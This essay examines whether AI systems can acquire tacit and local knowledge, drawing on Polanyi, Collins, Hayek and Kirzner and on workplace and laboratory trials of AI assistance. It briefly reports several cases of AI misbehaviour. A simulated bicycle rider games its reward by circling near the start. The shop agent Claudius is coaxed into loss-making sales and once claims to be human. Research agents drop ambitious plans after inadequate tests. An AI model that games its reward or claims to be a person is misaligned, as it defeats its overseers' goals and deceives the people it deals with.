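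Polanyi argued that people can teach a skill without putting all of it into words, because the pupil discovers for himself the part that the teacher cannot say. He cited an experiment in which the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The people soon showed signs of expecting a shock when those syllables appeared, but could not identify them when asked. They had learned from cases and consequences, without a rule, which is roughly how a machine learns too. The experimenters had the list of syllables, so they could easily have written down what these people knew but could not tell.

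Polanyi argued that people would rightly refuse to say that a machine thinks and feels, however perfectly it reproduced the outward actions of a mind. He may have been right, but a machine that warned of trouble as reliably as the foreman does would be just as useful to a steelworks whether or not it understood furnaces.

### Why nobody could build the laser from the papers

The sociologist Harry Collins thought that Polanyi's term "tacit knowledge" lumped together several kinds of knowledge that go unsaid for different reasons. He had come to the subject through his first published paper, a 1974 study of physicists trying to build a new type of gas laser, the TEA laser. Designs were in print and their readers were professionals, but none of the laboratories he studied got a laser working from written sources alone. Those that succeeded had been in touch with people who had already built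 one.

Some of what the papers lacked was quite ordinary. The length of one electrical lead turned out to matter, for example, but the early builders did not realise this and so had no reason to mention it. A visitor who copied the layout of a working laser would get the lead about right without knowing that he had learned anything. (Some laboratories also kept things back from their rivals, but that is secrecy and has nothing to do with being unable to explain.)

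Collins's *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers of his 2010 book on the subject, divides tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective. According to the summary of the book in Monoskop's *Harry Collins*, relational tacit knowledge consists of things that people could describe in principle if someone put in the effort. The length of the laser lead is an example. Once physicists knew that it mattered, they could print the figure, and any machine could store it. A machine could also learn this without being told, by comparing recordings of lasers that worked with recordings of lasers that didn't, if somebody had made them.

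Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, such as knowing how to balance on a bicycle. Collins does not regard it as a lasting obstacle to machines. According to *The Rise of the Machine* (Lowney, 2026), he thinks that the body works like a machine, that only human limitations keep us from following its rules, and that building a device that does the job amounts to making the skill explicit. A rider can't use Polanyi's formula for balancing because he can't measure the angle and do the calculation in time, but a motor with a sensor can.

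Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group. Knowledge Problem (2010) quotes Collins as saying that an individual can only "borrow" it, because English speakers decide as a group what counts as correct English, and keep changing it. He added that balancing on a bicycle takes somatic knowledge but riding one in traffic takes collective knowledge, since a rider must understand what other people on the road expect.

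Collins thought machines would fail at this third kind, at least for now. For example, he said a computer cannot tell when a writer has misspelled a word on purpose. A programmer could write an exception for certain conditions, but then the social understanding comes from the programmer. This seems right for hand-written software but fits language models less well. They learn from an enormous amount of writing that includes words misspelled for fun, and they usually recognize them without anyone having written an exception.

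So a group's writing can contain enough traces of its knowledge for a machine to learn much of it. But Collins is still partly right, because speakers keep changing their language after the training data ends. A model that nobody updates will gradually sound like someone who has been abroad for years, so it has to keep learning from the group, as people do.

### Six hundred rules and a doctor to type

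In the 1970s and 1980s many computer scientists tried to capture expertise by interviewing specialists and turning their answers into if-then rules. They called the resulting programs expert systems. MYCIN, which a team at Stanford developed to advise on serious infections, had several hundred such rules. A typical rule inferred a bacterium's identity, with a stated degree of confidence, from its shape, its reaction to a stain and a fact or two about the patient.

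Outside specialists who didn't know the source of the recommendations rated MYCIN's at least as highly as those of Stanford's own experts. But a doctor first had to examine the patient, look down the microscope and type in the findings. Polanyi had written that a textbook's list of symptoms is useless to a medical student who has not yet learned to apply it at the bedside, and MYCIN still depended on a doctor who had that skill.

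Getting the rules was also slow. Experts gave simple rules that failed on real cases, so the interviewers went back to ask for exceptions, which had exceptions of their own. Edward Feigenbaum, one of the founders of the field, called this the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Faster computers could run the rules more quickly but did not speed up the interviews.

In 2014 the economist David Autor named the general problem Polanyi's paradox. He used it to explain why computers had taken over so much clerical and assembly work but so little cleaning or waiting at tables, which people learn easily and cannot fully describe. Ten years later he was much more hopeful about machines. Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, quote him as saying that older computers excelled at set procedures and failed at tacit tasks, and that AI's abilities are "precisely the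 inverse". (This is a little too neat, since current models can also write and run ordinary programs.)

### Three customers who asked for credit

People no longer have to state the rule. Suppose the shopkeeper can usually tell whether a regular will pay next week. For each request for credit, someone has recorded whether the customer later paid and just two cues, whether he had been in during the past week and whether he hesitated before asking. Each cue counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent.

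A very small model gives each cue a weight, starting at zero. To make a forecast it adds up the weights of the cues that are present and converts the total s into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), so that a total of zero means 50%. When the outcome is known, training corrects every weight:

new weight = old weight + (outcome − forecast) × cue

The outcome is 1 if the customer paid and 0 if he didn't. Here are the first three customers:

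| Been in lately | Hesitated | Forecast | Paid? | Weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | yes | 0.50 and 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 62% | no | −0.12 and −0.62 |
| 1 | 0 | 47% | yes | 0.41 and −0.62 |

The model now estimates a 60% chance of paying for a recent visitor who asks directly and 45% for one who hesitates. Nobody specified that hesitation was a bad sign, and the shopkeeper could have relied on it without knowing. Three customers are far too few, because the second might have been honest and had his wallet stolen, but such accidents tend to average out over thousands of requests.

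A person still had to think of recording hesitation. Larger models remove much of that step. An engineer can feed in the whole conversation's sound and video as a long list of numbers, and put several layers of weights between that list and the forecast. During training, a procedure called backpropagation passes the correction back through all the layers, and the middle layers come to respond to combinations of sounds and movements that nobody chose.

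Faces show the difference well. The British police of Polanyi's day kept a file of 550 facial features on slides, such as sets of eyes, lips and chins, from which a witness could assemble a likeness. Polanyi noted that the result was only one clue among others, and that even a real photograph might not be enough. In *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues describe a webcam system that recognises up to 30 people at once. It turns each face into a list of numbers whose separate meanings nobody can interpret. (Some of them work for the company that sells it, so this is no independent test, but face recognition of this general sort is now commonplace.)

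Lowney thinks such networks closely resemble Polanyi's account of tacit knowing, with the inputs as the clues and the output as the whole. The middle layers, like a person's tacit knowledge, are hard to put into words. Ide and Talamàs describe knowledge stored this way as codifiable to machines but not to humans. That may be good enough for a retail chain, which can copy the shopkeeper's judgement to every branch, but nobody at head office will be able to say what the judgement consists of, or easily notice when it has stopped working.

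A machine can also learn by trial and reward, without examples from a person. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle. The program tried movements of the handlebars and the rider's weight, received a penalty for falling over, and gradually learned to stay up. They also wanted it to reach a goal, so they rewarded it for moving closer. Because they did not penalise it for moving away, it learned to ride in circles near the start.

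The circles show that this kind of learning needs a score that matches what people want. The program had a record of every lean and wobble, and unlimited attempts, but its score did not match what Randløv and Alstrøm wanted. A matching score would have been fairly easy to write for a bicycle, but it is harder to write one for a shop. Whether a customer pays is clear, but refusing him may lose the shop his business, his sister's business and some goodwill on the street, and somebody has to decide what each of these is worth.

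Chuma and colleagues connect this to an exchange between Polanyi and the economist Herbert Simon. Polanyi argued that to see a problem, you must already have some tacit sense of what would solve it. Simon answered that you need only a way to produce candidate answers and a test to identify good ones. Systems from AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, to AlphaProof, which proves theorems, support Simon up to a point, because the rules of the game or a proof checker supply an exact test. But Simon also expected people to be able to state the rules of thumb that guided the search. In these systems trained weights guide the search, so Chuma and colleagues conclude that with an exact test, the tacit part moves into the weights rather than disappearing. That seems fair, but it also means that the tacit part need not stay with people.

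A shortage of examples is a problem mainly for knowledge that is local as well as tacit. If each shop gets 30 requests for credit a year, a chain with 10,000 shops gets 300,000, which is plenty for learning what hesitation usually means but not much use for learning that one particular man always hesitates because he has a stammer. His shopkeeper knows this after two conversations. A model could also allow for it if it had his history or had learned enough about people in general to recognise a stammer. Ide and Talamàs point out that general-purpose models can learn new tasks with very little extra training, so the number of local examples a system needs is probably falling.

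### Driving without the theory

Driving was a standard example of a skill that machines would not acquire. Polanyi held that learning the theory of the motor car could not replace a driver's skill. He described a learner who has never seen a car and memorises the manual, but still has to find each part from the illustrations, sit at the wheel and try things out. The words sink to the back of his mind only gradually. Lowney reports that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought computers could never drive, because nobody could set out the skill as instructions. Collins agreed about driving in traffic, but his reason was that it requires social knowledge.

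By 2025 Waymo, a sister company of Google, was selling hundreds of thousands of driverless rides a week in several American cities. Its researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with human driving in the same areas. They estimated that the cars had 85% fewer crashes involving serious injury, though the margin of error is wide because such crashes are rare.

Asked whether Dreyfus and Collins were wrong, Lowney answers "Not really", because they had identified real differences between kinds of skill. This is generous, since their prediction about driving failed. Polanyi was closer to right, because he had claimed only that theory could not replace the skill. Engineers used cameras, lasers and radar to record what happens around a car, then trained models on the recordings and on simulated driving, instead of writing out the theory more thoroughly. They measured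 success by collisions avoided and passengers delivered. They also used detailed maps and many hand-written rules, so learning from examples was only part of their method.

The social part of driving has been harder. In late 2025 Waymo recalled its software after cars drove past school buses that had stopped to let children off. That December a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco, and a number of Waymo's cars stopped in the road. The company said that its cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but that many had sent its remote staff requests for confirmation, and the staff received too many at once. Human drivers mostly worked it out by watching one another. A company can fix either problem once it has happened, as Waymo set about doing, so these episodes suggest that machines acquire collective knowledge more slowly and with some human help, not that they can't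 acquire it.

The Cosmos Institute doubts that we can learn much about business from self-driving cars. It argues that driving mostly involves seeing things and moving in response, with few possible actions, whereas markets involve people's intentions and social meanings. It adds that AI is good at chess but poor at complicated games of social reasoning. That contrast was already doubtful in 2022, when Meta's program Cicero negotiated with human players in the board game Diplomacy and finished in the top tenth of those who had played more than one game. Still, a Diplomacy player knows the rules and can see who won, while a bank often waits years to find out whether its decisions were good.

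### What the bank did not film

The Cosmos Institute's bank manager, who feels uneasy about a borrower but cannot explain why, is a harder case than driving. The Institute argues that its objection about who chose the records applies to all data, since no dataset "encounters raw reality". It says that even telling a system to look for signs of trustworthiness builds in the judgement the system was supposed to learn.

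That is a good description of an expert system and of the credit model with its two cues. It is less convincing for a camera. Whoever installs a camera decides where it points and how sharp the picture is, but needn't know which movements show that a borrower is worried. The camera records the handshake whether or not anybody thinks handshakes matter, and a model with several layers can learn whether they do. So choosing what to record takes human judgement, but not necessarily the manager's.

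The Institute does not mention that her judgement also affects which repayments the bank can record. Suppose 100 people apply for loans. She refuses the 20 who make her uneasy, and 76 of the other 80 repay. The bank then has no repayment record for anyone who made her uneasy, and better cameras would not supply one. In the formula above, the cue for whatever bothered her is 0 in all 80 cases, so every correction to its weight is also 0 and the model learns nothing about it. If the bank lets this model decide, it will give the next 20 such applicants the same 95% chance of repaying as everyone else.

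The bank could instead train the model to predict her decisions, but this would copy her prejudices along with her instincts. Or it could lend to a few of the people she would have refused and see whether they repaid. This would cost money, but it would also test the Institute's assumption that she was right about them. For decades, banks have been replacing managers' impressions with credit scores based on facts such as missed payments, at least for ordinary consumer loans. A score predicts repayment from other evidence without capturing what the manager senses, and a lender may not care about the difference.

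The Cosmos Institute anticipates some of these replies. It grants that a system might learn from experience without anyone telling it what to look for, and that a reward could act as something like a personal stake. But it argues that the manager has to weigh the bank's money, her reputation and a long relationship with the borrower, and cannot reduce them to one number, whereas "a reward function can't evaluate its own weights". This objection is correct but limited. A system that scores a bad loan as ten times worse than a lost customer cannot learn from that score alone that the figure should have been five. But the bank also tells the manager what to value, sometimes badly, and the people who set her targets could set and revise the system's as well.

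The essay also moves too quickly from one difficulty to another. A machine could not learn what the manager noticed from an interview, because she cannot state it, or from the bank's files, because nobody filmed the meeting. But neither fact shows that a machine could not learn it from several thousand filmed meetings with known outcomes. That would be impossible only if the borrower's manner carried so little information that the manager was mostly guessing, if the relevant cases were too rare for her or a machine to learn from, or if people disagreed about what a good decision was.

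The loan officer can still keep her advantage for a long time because the bank has no record of her past meetings and cannot recover them by buying more computers. If it starts filming today, it may have to wait five years to learn whether she judged the borrower on a five-year loan correctly, and some borrowers will behave differently in front of a camera. Meanwhile, she will keep seeing people, including those who stop her in the street.

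## How much practical know-how have AI systems acquired so far?

When a company answers its customers by online chat, both sides type everything they say, so its records contain the whole conversation. The company usually also logs whether the problem was solved. If a machine can learn a skill from examples at all, it should be able to do so from these records.

### Copying the best agents

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer-support agents, most in the Philippines, who worked for a large American software company. The agents helped small businesses with technical problems in chats that lasted about 40 minutes. Starting in autumn 2020, the company gave many of them a tool that read each chat and suggested replies and links to the company's technical documents. The tool's developers had further trained one of OpenAI's GPT language models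 on past chats, marking which had ended well and which came from top performers. Agents could use, edit or ignore its suggestions.

The company could train only a few agents at a time, so agents got the tool in different months, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues used these differences in timing to estimate its effect. Suppose one agent gets the tool in November and goes from 2 solved problems an hour to 2.4, while a colleague who is still waiting goes from 2 to 2.1. The colleague improved by 0.1 without the tool, perhaps through practice or an easier month, so subtracting that from the first agent's gain of 0.4 leaves 0.3 for the tool. The actual estimate was also 0.3 more problems an hour, a gain of 15%. Managers decided who went first and might have favoured agents who were about to improve, but a small pilot with 22 randomly chosen agents gave similar figures.

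The gain was uneven. The least skilled fifth of agents solved 36% more problems an hour, while the most skilled fifth solved no more than before. Agents with the tool did as well after two months on the job as those without it did after more than six. Among the most skilled agents, the share of chats that ended in a solution fell slightly, and so did customer satisfaction.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the tool passed on the habits of the best agents. In their first abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Generative AI at Work* (2023), they wrote that it spread the "potentially tacit knowledge" of more able workers. In a later abstract, they changed this to "best practices". Brynjolfsson and Hitzig go further, citing the study as a case of AI overcoming Polanyi's paradox.

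Some of the results fit this reading. Once weaker agents had the tool, their messages became more like those of stronger agents. When the tool broke down for a while, agents who had used it still did better than before they had it, so they had evidently learned something. The gain was largest among those who had followed its advice most closely.

Still, "best practices" seems the safer wording. One suggestion was "Happy to help you get this fixed asap", and others pointed to documents the company had already written. The tool also improved agents' English. A better candidate for tacit knowledge is the best agents' habit of asking more questions before diagnosing the problem. A newcomer could have picked that up from the suggestions without anyone stating it as a rule, but nobody knows how much of the 15% came from habits like that. Even the subtlest of these habits left a complete record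 because the agents worked only through typed words, whereas the foreman listening to his furnace leaves no such record.

In the 2025 published version of their study, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond report that the tool helped most with moderately rare problems. Their data covered about 3 million chats, or roughly 580 per agent. If a problem comes up once in 2,000 chats, most agents will not have seen it, but the company will have about 1,500 examples. The system made no suggestion when it had too few examples of a situation.

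The economist Cunningham (2025), in *A Knowledge-Sharing Model of LLMs*, offers a simple model that helps to explain this. Suppose the answer to any question in a field depends on p separate factors, each of them equally uncertain at first, by an amount σ². If a system has seen r past questions that each taught it something new, its average squared error on a new question is

σ² × (p − r)

With 100 factors and 90 such questions, the average error is a tenth of what it was at the start. But on a question that has nothing in common with the 90, the system does as badly as if it had seen none of them. The same formula applies to people, who have seen different questions. Cunningham also thinks that language models are worse than people at extending what they have seen to new cases. He expected call centres to make little use of general chatbots, because their problems are unlike anything on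 the public internet. The software company addressed this by training the tool on its own chats.

### A bigger trial with smaller gains

The company introduced its tool two years before ChatGPT came out. The effects were smaller in the closest later study, although one might expect newer systems to do better. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at the Chinese retailer Alibaba in early 2024, with 5,940 support agents who had been in the job for less than a year. A random half got an assistant that suggested what the customer's problem was and what to do about it.

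Agents with the assistant identified the problem 3.2 seconds (8%) faster and finished the chat 5.7 seconds (1%) faster. Customers' ratings rose by 0.04 on a five-point scale. But nearly four in ten customers came back with the same problem within three days, whether or not the agent had the assistant.

Agents used the suggestions in only about a fifth of their chats, so the effect of using one must have been several times larger, but it would still have shortened a chat by only 4 or 5%. The small effect is more surprising because these were new agents, the group that gained most at the software company. One possible reason is that Alibaba's agents already had a searchable library of replies and standard procedures. The company may have written down most of what a good agent does before it introduced the assistant.

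The most skilled fifth of Alibaba's agents got worse, with lower ratings and more customers coming back. They had used the assistant less than other agents, so they were probably not relying on it too much. Ni and colleagues suspect that it disrupted how these agents switched between simultaneous chats. If so, the agents had a skill in dividing their attention that the suggestions lacked, and Alibaba may not have known about it until the trial.

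*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a review of the workplace evidence, reports that an AI coding assistant increased the number of tasks programmers completed in three field experiments at large firms, with the less experienced gaining most. It also describes a study in which management consultants who used GPT-4 on a task beyond its abilities were 19% less likely to reach a correct answer than those who worked without it.

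That last result suggests that people need some know-how of their own to use these systems well. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) asked people to teach themselves a technical subject, some with a language model and some with ordinary materials. How much the model helped depended on how well people could question it and check its answers, and those who were bad at this gained little or even did worse. Their grades and prior knowledge did not predict how much it helped.

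The software company's breakdowns suggest that the know-how passed to its workers, but this doesn't always happen. Gálvez and Lombardi (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, gave 1,174 adults a business problem to solve, with or without AI. The AI helped everyone, but it helped people with less education much more. When everyone then did another task without it, education still affected how well they did. This might not matter to a retail chain, since it can keep using the system.

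### Novices in a laboratory

Support agents work in writing, so they can use a written suggestion with little change. Laboratory work also requires manual skill and observation. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial from the summer of 2025 in which 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt a series of biology tasks without a teacher. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the leading AI models of the time as well as the internet. The other 76 had the internet but no AI.

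Four participants with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). A difference of one person means very little. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that about 19% would succeed without AI and 40% with it. The main result rules out very little because, at the much lower success rates they got, a trial of this size had only about a one in three chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds.

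They therefore pooled the results of all the tasks afterwards, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of novices would manage a task without AI, about 28% would manage it with AI, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 52%. The range includes no effect and even some harm. But people with AI got further at 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, so a modest benefit seems more likely than none.

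The models had done much better on written biology tests, including tests of laboratory troubleshooting, where the best models beat human experts. Hong and colleagues chose them partly for these scores. But experts had written the test questions in technical language, while a novice at the bench has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it well enough to get a useful answer, and recognise a bad answer. Cunningham's model suggests another difference, which is that a test question usually resembles something already published, but a particular novice's mistake may not.

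After eight weeks, people in both groups said YouTube had helped them most, more than any single AI model. Those who had AI had less faith in it than they did in week two, while those without it had become more convinced that it would have helped.

Hong and colleagues think that video may convey this sort of skill better than text, and one of their results supports this. Specialists had expected cell culture to be hard for novices, because people normally learn it from a mentor. Yet 55% of the novices without AI succeeded, as did 69% of those with AI. This is some evidence against the view that such skills pass only from person to person. Either cell culture involves less tacit knowledge than the specialists believed, or people can learn much of that knowledge from online videos.

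The trial also did not separate what the models knew from how much of it they could convey to a beginner through a screen. Polanyi's skilled teachers had trouble conveying what they knew, too. A system with its own cameras and robot arms would not have to explain anything, and might do much better or much worse. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with the models of 2026, which may make fewer of the errors that misled people in this one.

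### Two papers and two rejections

AI research requires no physical work, and all its materials are already on a computer. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found two teams that had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made them public. They gave each paper's central question to an agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and further credit for experiments. Members of the original teams then reviewed the agent's write-ups as they would conference submissions.

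The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments, with hardly any technical help. Twelve collaborators had made forecasts beforehand, and 9 of the 11 who answered the relevant question had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix.

Both papers were still bad. One scored 2 and the other 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the second, complained that after trying a few signals without success, the agent concluded that no such signal existed.

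The agents started with ideas much like those of the original teams but dropped the most ambitious ones after small tests that could not have shown whether those ideas would work. One agent had planned to explore for 42 hours but chose a method after 5. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, although they could see the balance and their instructions encouraged them to use it.

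Criticism did not help the agents much either. Each agent could send its drafts to an AI reviewer, which rejected every one, often for reasons that the human reviewers later gave. But the reviews listed fatal faults alongside minor ones, and the agents responded to both in the same way, mostly by adding caveats. When a more lenient reviewing tool recommended acceptance, both agents gave its opinion too much weight.

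Herbert Simon's method of generating candidate answers and testing them suits research tasks with a fixed score, and AI agents have already beaten human experts at some of these, such as speeding up the training of a small language model. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study had candidates but no exact test, and they seem to have lacked an experienced researcher's sense of which objections are fatal to a paper and which need only a footnote, a good example of what people usually mean by tacit judgement. AI systems may yet acquire this judgement, because an AI reviewer that could reliably tell good research from bad would provide a score to train on. Kirgis and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows whether their AI reviewer can do this, because it was never given a good paper to review.

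Two papers are a tiny sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Other people's AI systems have had papers accepted under blind review, one at a workshop and another at a major conference, though the second was prepared with some human help. Kirgis and colleagues reply that such reviews are close to a lottery, since a second committee would reject about half of the papers that NeurIPS accepts. Their own two reviews might be noisy too, but neither paper came close to passing.

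Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in nearly all the same ways. Both companies have since released stronger models, and the researchers plan to test more of them on a larger set of papers. Until then, the result applies mainly to models from mid-2026.

### A fridge, some baskets and an iPad

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's argument about shopkeepers has had a small trial. In 2025, the AI company Anthropic and the testing firm Andon Labs let the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, as Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes. The shop was a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, called Claudius, chose the stock, found wholesalers and set the prices. According to Willison's *Project Vend*, it could search the web and keep notes, and it talked to customers through the office messaging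 system.

Claudius lost money. Anthropic reports that mischievous employees talked it into selling things far too cheaply, especially tungsten cubes, and that it once claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. None of the knowledge it needed about tungsten was local or tacit, since a wholesaler's invoice gives the cost of a cube and working out the loss on a sale takes only subtraction. But Claudius was bad at refusing people, which a corner shop owner does every week when someone she doesn't trust asks for credit.

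For the second round, later that year, Anthropic and Andon Labs gave Claudius a newer model, better tools and revised instructions. They also added a second AI agent, Seymour Cash, to set goals and approve Claudius's plans. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, the shop became profitable and mostly stopped having weeks with losses, although the agents still had serious weaknesses when working on their own.

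IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) points out that all the changes were made together, so nobody can tell which of them worked. The improvement therefore doesn't show that Claudius had learned to run a shop. Some of it may be due to the newer model. Some may be due to the people who studied the first round's mistakes and redesigned the business around them, in which case Claudius was following procedures that they had learned were needed.

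Andon Labs has since moved on to full-sized shops and cafés. Shopifreaks' *Andon Labs scales its AI-run vending machine experiment into autonomous AI-operated stores* (2026) summarises an interview in which co-founder Lukas Petersson said that no human makes the decisions in them. At Andon Market in San Francisco, an agent called Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by telephone and hired two full-time staff. This is the company's own account and includes no profit figures. Running a shop is a much larger job than running a vending machine, and if Luna can keep it going for years, that will be evidence for the compute-centric view. For now, the two staff still meet the customers. On Hayek's view, it matters how much they decide and how much of what they notice reaches Luna.

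### Learning on the job

Claudius could take notes, but people had to correct many of its habits. Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI systems generally have this weakness. In his June 2025 essay *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, he called the lack of continual learning, or learning while working, a huge bottleneck (Patel, 2025). He had probably spent more than a hundred hours trying to build small AI tools for producing his podcast. He concluded that large companies had failed to reorganise around AI because it was "genuinely hard to get normal humanlike labor out of LLMs", not because the companies were stuffy.

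His argument rests on how companies deploy these models. They normally stop training a model before deploying it, and its weights then stay the same. Suppose an AI assistant in the corner shop gives credit to the wrong man in March, and the shopkeeper explains why that was a mistake. The model can use her explanation for the rest of that conversation. But its weights haven't changed, so it may repeat the mistake in a new conversation in April, whereas a human assistant who was no cleverer would probably remember what she said.

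Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made a similar complaint to Patel that October. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Willison quotes him as saying that an agent should be like an employee or intern, but that people could not yet use one that way.

Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that this matters less, because models that never learned on the job could still transform the economy as people rebuilt their work around what the models can do. He may well be right, but a firm that rebuilds its work so that nobody needs to know the customers is doing without local knowledge rather than getting its AI to absorb it.

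In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel also noted that AI companies were paying for practice environments that teach models one skill after another, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. People, he observed, do not need to rehearse every program they might use. He argued that if models will soon learn on the job, this training is pointless, and if they won't, human-level AI is not close.

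Excel is much the same in every office, so it makes sense to train an AI to use it once and copy the skill, even if every copy could also learn for itself. This kind of advance training suits knowledge that is tacit but not local. It doesn't help with knowledge of one particular office, such as whose spreadsheet always has a mistake, which is where Patel's complaint is strongest.

By late 2026 developers had several partial remedies. The simplest is memory, which usually means the agent writes notes and rereads them later. Notes work well for a fact such as the farmer's price for eggs. They work less well for a skill, because the agent has to put what it has learned into words, which is the difficulty Polanyi described. An assistant that has slowly become good at guessing who will pay might write down "be careful with people who hesitate", but that note would help about as little as the rule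 for balancing a bicycle helps someone learning to ride.

A longer context avoids some of this loss. The context is the text, sound or pictures that a model can take in at once, and in some models it now holds about a million tokens (words or pieces of words). The assistant can then reread what people said instead of its own summary. But a shopkeeper who hears and speaks 10,000 words a day accumulates about 3 million words in a working year, so even a million tokens would hold only a few months of talk, and nothing she saw. Even if everything fits, the model may still use it poorly. Kirgis and colleagues' agents kept a running log of their research and had access to their instructions for all six days, but they still drifted from explicit rules about reviews, exploration and the length of the paper.

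Continued training comes closest to how a person learns, because it changes the model's weights and so can store knowledge that nobody has put into words. The customer-support tool, a general model trained on one company's chats, was an early example. But it needed many chats with known outcomes, and it learned in batches, so it could not pass on an agent's clever reply to her colleagues until someone retrained it. Training on a narrow set of new examples can also damage a model's existing skills. A single shop would produce few examples, and many of their outcomes would take months to appear.

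In December 2025, Patel predicted on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that AI companies would probably release something they called continual learning in 2026, but that reaching the human level might take another 5 to 10 years. The remedies so far have let agents work for days at a time without starting over. There is much less public evidence that an agent gets better at a particular job from month to month.

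People's progress is easier to measure than an AI system's. In the customer-support study, agents who never had the tool solved about 1.8 problems an hour when they started and about 2.5 after eight to ten months. Measuring an AI agent the same way would mean keeping one model in one workplace for most of a year. Companies rarely do this because a better model usually comes out first. When they switch to it, the figures improve whether or not the old model had learned anything about the job.

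## Does some knowledge exist only once people act?

An AI assistant could work in a corner shop for ten years, forget nothing, and still be unable to look up whether local people would buy hot lunches at £6, because nobody has sold any there. Supporters of the knowledge-as-process view think that much of the knowledge an economy needs likewise doesn't exist until people act. This is their best argument, because it doesn't depend on any weakness of machines.

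In *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, a lecture he first gave in 1968, Hayek (2002) observed that holding a race, an examination or a poetry contest would be absurd if we knew beforehand who would win. He complained that economists' model of "perfect competition" assumes that everyone already knows the facts that competing firms are supposed to find out, so the model describes the situation after competition has ended.

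Hayek argued that competition has to discover which things are worth having, as well as the right prices for them. Petrol, for example, was a nearly worthless by-product of making lamp oil until there were cars. Competition also has to discover people's abilities. A shopkeeper may be very good at guessing how much soup a street will eat on a wet Tuesday, but she could not report this ability to a planning agency, because she has no reason to discover it until somebody wants soup. Hayek concluded that competition matters only to the extent that nobody can predict its results, and that it works partly by disappointing people's expectations.

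Hayek admitted that it is hard to check how well competition discovers facts, because it is needed only when the observer doesn't already know them, and such an observer can't tell how many it missed. He could only compare whole societies, and he thought that those using competition had clearly done better. The economist Vernon Smith tested markets in a classroom by giving each trader a private value and watching prices approach a figure that only he could calculate. Because Smith had chosen all the values himself, he was testing how markets use scattered knowledge, not whether they create any. *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure* (Witt, 2013) treats the use and the creation of knowledge as two separate claims in Hayek's work.

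Hayek also conceded that an economy would produce more if all the knowledge that anyone had or "could acquire" were available in one place and could be fed into a computer, a concession that AI has made more interesting. He thought this an unfair standard for judging markets, because nobody knew how to reach it. His argument therefore depends on how, without market competition, a central planner would get the knowledge that people could acquire but don't yet have.

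Lavoie (1985) thought that some knowledge exists only once people act. In *National Economic Planning*, he used "the knowledge problem" as his own name for an argument he credited to Mises, Hayek and Israel Kirzner, another economist of the Austrian school. His version stresses rivalry, meaning that people with separate plans get in one another's way. Suppose a baker and a café owner both want the same second-hand oven. The baker expects to pay £800. When the café owner offers £900, the baker has to work out whether a bigger oven would let her supply the local school, which she had never considered, and she ends up paying £1,100. That morning nobody, including the baker, knew the oven was worth £1,100 to her. If a planner had simply assigned the oven, there would have been no bidding and nobody would have found that out.

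Econlib's *Don Lavoie on the Continuing Relevance of the Knowledge Problem* reproduces a passage in which Lavoie compared profit and loss to DNA, because both carry information about what has worked. He argued that planning discards profit and loss without replacing them. This is a fair criticism of any plan that settles all the conflicts on paper before anyone acts, because the baker then never has to think about the school. It goes too far against a planner like Cottrell and Cockshott's, who lets shoppers bid for consumer goods and adjusts output afterwards.

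### Marbles in the kitchen

Kirzner was interested in the person who notices something. In a story of his that the Cosmos Institute retells, a mother has tried everything to calm a teething child. A travelling salesman sells her a colourful toy for five dollars, and the child is delighted. Then she sees that the toy is only marbles in a clear plastic container, which she could have made in her kitchen for less than a dollar.

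She had all the facts but did not act on them. Kirzner called what she had information-knowledge and what she lacked action-knowledge, a distinction he set out in the short note *Information-Knowledge and Action-Knowledge*. He called the ability to notice such chances alertness and thought it was what entrepreneurs contribute. Mises Wire's *Kirzner on Knowledge vs. Information* quotes his complaint that economists assume people will use information once they have it, and so misunderstand advertising, much of which aims to make people act on what they already know.

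The Cosmos Institute infers that alertness is hard to program because it isn't a matter of drawing conclusions from known data. The marbles are a poor example. If the mother had 50 kinds of object in her kitchen, they made 1,225 possible pairs, and a machine could have checked every one and picked out the few that would rattle and shine. Some of what looks like alertness may be a search that people are too busy to do. It would be harder for a machine to determine that this child would like the marbles, and the mother didn't know that herself until the child stopped crying.

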